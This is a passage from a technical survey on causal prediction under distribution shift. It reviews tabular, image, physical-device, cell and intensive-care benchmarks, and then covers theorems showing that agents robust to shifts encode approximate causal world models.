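where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ holds the features they call non-causal, and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. In training $s = 1$. Suppose that $r$ is a single feature, that $x$ and $r$ are independent with variance 1, and that $a = b = 1$. Predicting from $x$ alone then has risk 2 whether $s$ is $1$ or $-1$, while the predictor with both features has risk 1 if $s$ stays at 1 and risk 5 if it becomes $-1$. The simulation shows that an unstable feature can do harm, but it is an odd illustration of the causal theory. If the formula is the structural equation of $y$, then $r$ is a cause of the target and changing $s$ changes the target's mechanism.

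In their reply, Machlanski and colleagues accept the empirical result but dispute its interpretation. They criticise Nastl and Hardt for calling features causal without first checking whether those features were stable. Without labelled data from the new environment, such a check can use only the training environments, and only eight of the 16 tasks had two or more that were large enough. Machlanski and colleagues also acknowledge that studies rarely measure every cause of a target, and that effects of the target can be stable across all the environments of interest. Both sides therefore agree that selecting features that look like causes is not a reliable way to build predictors that generalise.

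### Measuring hidden common causes

Reddy and colleagues attribute the same results to shifts in hidden common causes, using the theory discussed earlier. Their evidence from real data comes from eight of the tasks, for which they estimated how much information the environment carries about the features, about the target, and about each of these given the other. All the estimates were clearly above zero.

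However, some of the numbers can't be right. Their measure of concept shift is $I(Y;E \mid X)$, the information that the environment adds about the target once the features are known. For a yes-or-no target this is at most 1 bit, because the target itself contains at most 1 bit, but the estimates for seven of the eight tasks lie between 1.88 and 2.13. The estimates also violate the chain rule, which requires $I(X;E) + I(Y;E \mid X)$ to equal $I(Y;E) + I(X;E \mid Y)$. For food stamps, the first sum is $0.108 + 2.118 = 2.226$ and the second is $0.030 + 0.126 = 0.156$. If the other three estimates are correct, the concept shift for this task is only about 0.05.

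Correct estimates wouldn't identify the cause of the shift either. Different eligibility rules across states would also change the relationship between household features and food stamps, even without a hidden common cause. Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to list possible hidden common causes. Its suggestions, such as state economic policy, are plausible but not based on measurements.

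They also found that relationships tended to be more stable with larger feature groups. When a larger group raised accuracy, the estimated concept shift fell in 89 to 94% of comparisons, depending on the method. Extra features that were proxies for hidden causes would be expected to produce this pattern, but the finding relies on the same doubtful estimates. Reddy and colleagues concede that no finite set of measured features can fully remove the ambiguity that hidden causes create.

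The choice of learning method also mattered. With all features, XGBoost was 3.7 points more accurate in the new environment than an ordinary neural network. This gap was much larger than the one between using all features and using the arguably causal ones. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, argues that boosting copes better with hidden-cause shifts in tabular data than methods designed for new environments.

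### Image benchmarks

Earlier research on images had reached a similar impasse. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that many reported improvements over ERM came from inconsistent experiments. They built DomainBed, a common test with seven image datasets and nine training algorithms, including ERM and IRM. For each algorithm and held-out environment, they tried 20 random choices of settings. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all, and concluded that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the best methods.

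ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, its average accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the previous best method. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four styles, it reached 67.5%, compared with 65.5%. Part of this improvement probably comes from a larger network and from training on randomly cropped and recoloured images. The comparison within DomainBed is fairer because the other algorithms had the same advantages.

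Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute much of the earlier confusion to how researchers choose settings. They can choose them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, by leaving out one training environment at a time, or by looking at the test environment. The last option gives an algorithm information it wouldn't have in use, as happened with IRM in the original Coloured MNIST experiment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend treating an algorithm as incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

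DomainBed fairly tests whether specialised methods help on its datasets, but it reveals little about the causal argument. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Coloured MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to labels. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces its own benchmark, also objects that these datasets contain no deliberately introduced misleading correlation that reverses in the test environment. For example, cartoons of dogs look different from photographs of dogs, but the photographs contain no pattern that goes with one label there and a different label in cartoons.

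### What a benchmark has to contain

In Coloured MNIST, for example, the digit predicts the label with 75% accuracy, while the colour predicts it with only 10% accuracy in the test environment. If the colour's test accuracy were 78% instead, a network that looked only at the colour would beat one that looked only at the digit, both in training and in the test. It would score higher despite relying entirely on an unstable feature, because the colour's accuracy would not have fallen below the digit's.

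In 2025, Olawale Salaudeen and co-authors also argued more generally that if models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the new one, no harmful shift has occurred. The benchmark therefore can't show whether causal predictors withstand one. Machlanski and colleagues cite earlier work by Salaudeen's group for the requirement that a benchmark's shift be strong enough to reverse the misleading correlation.

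All 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks fit this description, since the full models were ahead in both the training domain and the new one. The objection is a sound defence of the theory, but it gives weaker support for using only causal features in practice. Nastl and Hardt took their shifts from differences between real populations and did not design them to be mild. If such differences seldom reverse a correlation, using all the features is usually the right decision.

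*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added misleading correlations to clinical data and reversed them in the test environment. Specialised methods did significantly better than ERM only when the correlation was so extreme that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance in the test. Even then, they were far less accurate than ERM was on data without the added correlation.

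### Tests with known interventions

Experiments on physical devices and cells avoid one problem of the tabular studies, because researchers know which variable they changed. Kostin and colleagues used the light tunnel from the previous section, with sensor readings instead of images as features. The target was the reading of one light sensor. They trained on 10,000 measurements from each of three environments. One was the tunnel in its normal state, and in the other two they had intervened on variables hidden from the model. The test environment had a different intervention, which shifted the data strongly.

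Causal selection did help here. The ordinary model trained on the pooled data had the largest average error in the test environment, and anchor regression had the second largest. A model that used only the features in ICP's output did better than both. With few labelled examples, the best results came from the procedure described earlier, which chooses among all the feature sets that ICP did not reject. Kostin and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs and measured errors on 6,000 new examples. However, the comparison covers only one target and one test intervention, in a machine built to have known causes.

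The result did not hold for images from the same tunnel. The task was to predict the brightness of the light from a camera image, using features from the pretrained model CLIP. The training environments were the normal state, a changed aperture and a changed shutter speed. ERM, IRM and Group DRO produced nearly the same model, and all three had high errors in the test environment. Kostin and colleagues attribute this to training environments that differed too little and to features flexible enough to fit all of them. With 512 features and three environments, an invariance condition excludes very few predictors.

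Their second dataset comes from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time in RPE1 cells, a human cell line. Kostin and colleagues took the ten most active genes, chose one at random as the target and used the other nine to predict its activity. They trained on unmodified cells and on cells from three of the experiments, and tested on the environment with the largest shift. They left out the experiment that suppressed the target gene, so no intervention acted on the target directly.

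Even so, ICP rejected every feature set, including when it compared only some of the environments, so its prediction was a constant. Kostin and colleagues attribute this to the many unmeasured genes that affect several of the ten at once, and possibly to nonlinear relationships. They had to give their own procedure all 512 subsets of the nine predictor genes as candidates, which amounts to using no causal knowledge. Knowing which gene the experimenters suppressed was not enough to narrow down the candidates, because that gene can affect the target through genes outside the model.

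### Intensive care

A hospital that receives a model from elsewhere usually knows neither the causal graph nor how its own data differ from the training data. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, studied this situation using records from 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. They used anchor regression, which keeps all the features instead of selecting causal ones, but penalises errors that differ systematically between databases. They also extended the method to boosted trees.

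They trained on up to six databases of broadly similar patients and used the other three only for testing. One of those three comes from a Chinese children's hospital, one covers only patients with a suspected infection, and one, from the Chicago area, has sparser records. The models predicted kidney failure, circulatory failure, and the blood levels of two substances that doctors use to detect these conditions.

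The gains were small but fairly consistent. For creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the penalty lowered the boosted trees' squared error by about 1% in four of the databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital. For the linear model, the clearest gains were 1 to 3% in three databases, including the children's hospital. Error differed between databases by much more than any of these gains.

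Londschien and colleagues argue that percentages understate the benefit. They also measured how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally accurate model of its own. By that measure, the penalty roughly doubled the value of the outside data for several databases. The children's hospital had the largest percentage gain, but outside data were worth least there, since fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the outside model even when that model was trained with the penalty.

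These are the gains at a good value of $\gamma$, the strength of the penalty, but that value is difficult to find. The usual method leaves out one training database at a time and picks the $\gamma$ that works best on average. It typically chose a value between 1, which is ordinary training, and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider this reasonable for a similar hospital but too low for the three unusual ones. When they shrank the linear model's coefficients ten times as strongly, the best $\gamma$ was about ten times smaller, which no existing theory explains.

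Using diagnosis codes as the anchor reduced errors in some databases, which is better than the theory predicts. The codes violate the assumption that nothing else in the model affects the anchor, because staff usually assign them at the end of a patient's stay.

### Where causal selection helped

A strong shift favours causal selection only if some of the measured features keep a stable relationship with the target. The light tunnel's sensor data had such features, and causal selection beat ordinary training there. A strong intervention changed relationships that the ordinary model relied on, but the features ICP selected still predicted well. ICP could find those features because the training interventions differed enough. The RPE1 experiment also had a large shift, but no set of measured genes had a stable relationship with the target.

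The tabular tasks met neither condition. The full models did not fail badly enough for a cautious predictor to overtake them, and the features classed as causal were often unstable or nearly uninformative. On average, XGBoost was 4 points less accurate in the training environments with only the causal features than with all of them. The causal model could catch up in the new environment only if its accuracy fell by at least 4 points less than the full model's, but it fell by 3 points more.

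## Does adapting to many shifts require a causal model?

So far, we have argued that if we know the causal graph and the shift set, we can work out which predictors hold under those shifts. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a converse in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent makes nearly the best decision under a large enough set of shifts, anyone who can see how its decisions change from shift to shift can extract an approximately correct causal model of its environment.

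The idea goes back to a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem is much weaker than this summary. It shows only that some optimal regulator acts as a deterministic function of the system's state, and a regulator that always does the same thing would meet that condition.

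### Regret and the decision setting

An agent observes some variables, makes a decision $D$ and receives a utility $U$, which depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns observations into decisions. The regret of a policy in an environment is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy there:

$$\delta = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

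Prediction is a special case in which the decision is the prediction and the utility is the negative of the loss. Regret in an environment is then the predictor's risk there minus the lowest risk achievable there.

The shifts in the theorem are local interventions, which apply a fixed function to a variable's value regardless of the other variables. For example, a local intervention might add 2 to the value, change its sign or fix it at 3. A shift can also be a mixture that applies one local intervention with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$. Richens and Everitt chose this class because we can define it without knowing the graph, whereas giving a variable new parents might create a cycle. The class is still broad because mixtures, like the stochastic shift interventions described earlier, can give a variable any distribution.

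The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- Its decision does not affect any variable that influences the utility. A forecast satisfies this if nobody acts on it.
- No single policy is best under every distribution of the environment. If one were, the agent could follow it without knowing anything about the environment.

The variables must also have finitely many values and include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them all. If the agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the utility's ancestors. This holds for almost all models, except in coincidental cases, such as when one variable changes only the spread of another and the utility depends only on the average. Changing the first variable then never alters the best decision, so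 the agent's decisions cannot reveal it.

### Finding the point where the decision switches

An example with two possible decisions shows how the proof works. The numbers come from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). Suppose that 70% of people who were not exposed to a virus are healthy, compared with 10% of those who were. A doctor must diagnose each patient as "healthy" or "ill" without seeing them, and gets utility 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. We know this utility function but not the percentages, and we can only describe a shift and ask which diagnosis the doctor would give.

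If nobody has been exposed, the doctor says "healthy". If an intervention has made everyone ill, the doctor says "ill". Now mix the two, so that with probability $q$ nobody has been exposed and otherwise everyone is ill. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that an unexposed person is healthy. The diagnosis "healthy" is right with probability $qp$ and "ill" with probability $1 - qp$. The doctor should therefore switch from "ill" to "healthy" where $qp = \tfrac12$, which gives

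$$p = \frac{1}{2q_{\text{switch}}}.$$

We ask about many values of $q$ and find that the answer changes at $\tfrac57$, so $p = 0.7$.

Next, suppose everyone has been exposed. The doctor now says "ill", so we mix this shift with one that makes everyone healthy. The doctor's answer changes when the first shift has probability $\tfrac59$, which means an exposed person is ill with probability 0.9. Setting exposure changes the probability of illness from 0.3 to 0.9, so exposure is a cause of illness.

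We still don't know the fraction $e$ of people who are exposed. The overall probability of illness is $0.3 + 0.6e$. To find $e$, we leave exposure alone and again mix in the shift that makes everyone healthy. If the answer changes at $\tfrac56$, the probability of illness is 0.6, so $e$ is one half. We have recovered the whole causal model from a series of two-way choices, without observing anyone's exposure or health.

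The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that enter the utility directly to their causes, then to the causes of those. Each step uses a shift for which the switching point depends on only one unknown probability. The proof distinguishes a variable's parents from its other ancestors by fixing all the other variables and testing whether changing the candidate still makes a difference.

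### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents have some regret, so the point where they switch determines $p$ only approximately. In the first mixture, the expected utilities of the two diagnoses differ by $|1 - 1.4q|$. A doctor whose regret never exceeds 0.1 can give either answer whenever this difference is at most 0.1, so the switch can come at any $q$ between 0.64 and 0.79. The recovered value of $p$ then lies between 0.64 and 0.78. With a regret of at most 0.01, it lies between 0.693 and 0.707. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered probabilities grows linearly with regret when regret is small.

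Weak causal effects can go undetected. If 65% of exposed people were healthy instead of 10%, a doctor with regret up to 0.1 might switch at the same point for exposed and unexposed people. Richens and Everitt's method includes an arrow only when the error bounds rule out its absence, so the recovered graph contains no false arrows but may omit weak ones.

They also prove the converse, that an agent whose causal model has slightly wrong probabilities can find policies with regret proportional to the error, for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent can therefore achieve low regret across all these shifts if and only if it has an approximate causal model.

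Richens and Everitt tested the extraction method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated the agent by computing the best decision and choosing at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one stayed within the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the method identified the direction of causation in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Extraction therefore tolerates fairly large regret in very small models, but the simulation didn't test whether a trained system would have low regret under so many shifts.

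### Why a fixed rule needs less knowledge

The theorem seems to conflict with the earlier result that the rule for predicting severity from exposure holds however the exposure and fever equations change. That rule uses only the expected severity at each exposure, so someone could apply it without knowing that fever exists.

The two results use different standards, worst-case risk and regret. The exposure rule has the lowest worst-case risk if the thermometer might get stuck, but that does not mean its regret is low. The table compares the rule with the ordinary trained predictor and with a predictor that knows which shift has occurred and adapts to it.

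| Shift | Best predictor after the shift | Its risk | Regret of $X_1$ | Regret of $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| fever reads 2 too high | $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2 - 1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| fever changes sign | $\tfrac12 X_1 - \tfrac12 X_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| fever stuck at 3 | $X_1$ | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| severity changes sign, and fever responds | $-\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$ | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

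The exposure rule's risk is 1 in each of the first four rows, so its guarantee holds, but the rule has zero regret only when the thermometer is stuck. The last row changes the target's mechanism, a kind of shift that the guarantee for parent-based prediction excludes but that the theorem's agent must also handle.

Adapting requires causal knowledge that the training distribution doesn't contain. In the first section, a second SCM with every arrow reversed, $X_2 \to Y \to X_1$, produced exactly the same joint distribution as the running model. Suppose we learn that an intervention has changed the sign of $X_2$. In the running model, where $X_2$ is an effect, severity stays as it was and the best predictor becomes $\tfrac12 X_1 - \tfrac12 X_2$. In the reversed model, the change passes on to $Y$ and $X_1$, and the best predictor is still $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$. Choosing the wrong one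 of these gives a risk of 3.5 in either model. Predicting $X_1$ has risk 1 in both, so someone content with that risk doesn't need to know which way the arrows point. (The theorem itself covers only variables with finitely many values, but the reasoning is the same.)

Richens and Everitt conclude that some transfer learning problems contain a hidden causal discovery problem. If the available data can't determine the direction of the arrows, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under every shift in the theorem's class. Unlabelled data from the new environments can help, because if an intervention on the target changes a feature's distribution, the target must be a cause of that feature.

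### What the extracted model reveals about the agent

In *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, Dalcy objects to the term "world model" because the theorem is about behaviour. It proves that an outside observer can reconstruct the causal graph by querying the agent, not that the agent represents the graph internally or consults it when deciding. A lookup table with the best decision for every shift would satisfy the theorem without doing any causal reasoning. Dalcy compares this with the classic result that we can derive a utility function from a consistent gambler's bets, even though the gambler may not calculate with one.

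The extracted model also depends on the observer's choice of variables. Dalcy imagines questioning a person or a language model about health, first in terms of sodium intake and blood pressure, then in terms of dietary habits and cardiovascular risk. Each set of questions would yield a different causal graph, and there would be no particular reason to treat either graph as the form in which the person or model stores the knowledge. I think this objection succeeds against the stronger reading of the title but doesn't refute the theorem. Richens and Everitt formally claim that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, which can be true of a lookup table.

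Dalcy also objects to the first assumption, because the theorem's agent receives a description of the shift directly, whereas real agents learn about changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt answer that adapting to an unknown shift is strictly harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that adapts without the description could also adapt with it, by ignoring it, so the theorem covers that agent too.

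This reply is logically sound, but in some tasks no such agent can exist. The doctor in the example sees no patients and so can't tell, without a description of the shift, whether everyone is ill or everyone is healthy. Any method of choosing a diagnosis, including tossing a coin, therefore has a regret of at least $\tfrac12$ in at least one of those two environments. The theorem applies to agents that aren't given a description of the shift only when they can learn enough about it from their observations.

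In their planning paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan consider an agent that has to work out the shift for itself. An agent that knows the shift can update its model and plan as usual, but this one must track a joint probability distribution over the state of the world and the shift, because each observation depends on both. They prove that, for a finite planning horizon, the value of the best plan is still a piecewise linear and convex function of these probabilities, a property that standard planning methods rely on. But the agent in their framework starts with a causal model, so the result is about how to use such a model rather than whether an agent must have one.

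The proof of the original theorem also requires hiding some of the agent's inputs. Richens and Everitt count this as a local intervention, but Dalcy points out that it isn't one, because fixing an input at a constant value would also alter everything else the input affects. Hiding the input only from the agent changes the structure of the decision problem, so the agent has to be robust to that kind of change as well.

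### Decisions that affect the environment

The second assumption excludes most control problems, since a robot or a driver changes the environment by acting. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that a causal model is still necessary when decisions affect the utility through the environment. Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of an agent that controls a sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and gets a reward for wet grass minus a penalty for using the sprinkler.

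The algorithm in the workshop paper assumes that we already know which variables the decision affects directly and how the probabilities of those variables depend on their causes. In the sprinkler example, we would have to supply the probability of wet grass for each combination of rain and sprinkler, and the algorithm would recover the rest of the causal model. It also assumes an agent with zero regret. Under these assumptions, one such agent can be enough to recover the model for a whole group of agents. We can then calculate the best policies for the others, even if they have different information.

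### New goals instead of new environments

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know to pursue many goals in an environment that doesn't change. They consider goals made up of as many as $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent's probability of achieving any such goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible. If an action leads from one state to another with probability $P$, an observer can estimate $P$ from the agent's policy with an error of at most

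$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = \tfrac12$ and goals of up to 51 steps, the bound is 0.10 for a perfect agent and 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often. An agent that pursues long-term goals must therefore predict accurately even if it often fails. By contrast, even an optimal policy for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may contain no information about these probabilities.

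In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound. Yet the average error of the extracted probabilities was low, and it fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents mastered longer goals. As with the earlier theorem, Richens and colleagues say their result shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

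They also show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose two variables change together at each time step and one causes the other. The probabilities of moving between joint states are generally compatible with either direction of causation. An agent can plan for any goal using those probabilities alone, but after an intervention on one variable, it needs to know whether the other will respond.

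None of these theorems requires designers to build a causal graph into an agent. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares learned models that receive the correct graph with models that don't. When the models could observe the full state and had matched training data, the graph made no difference to their errors outside the training distribution. When they could observe only part of the state, the graph limited how far errors spread. It also helped when the layout of the environment changed.
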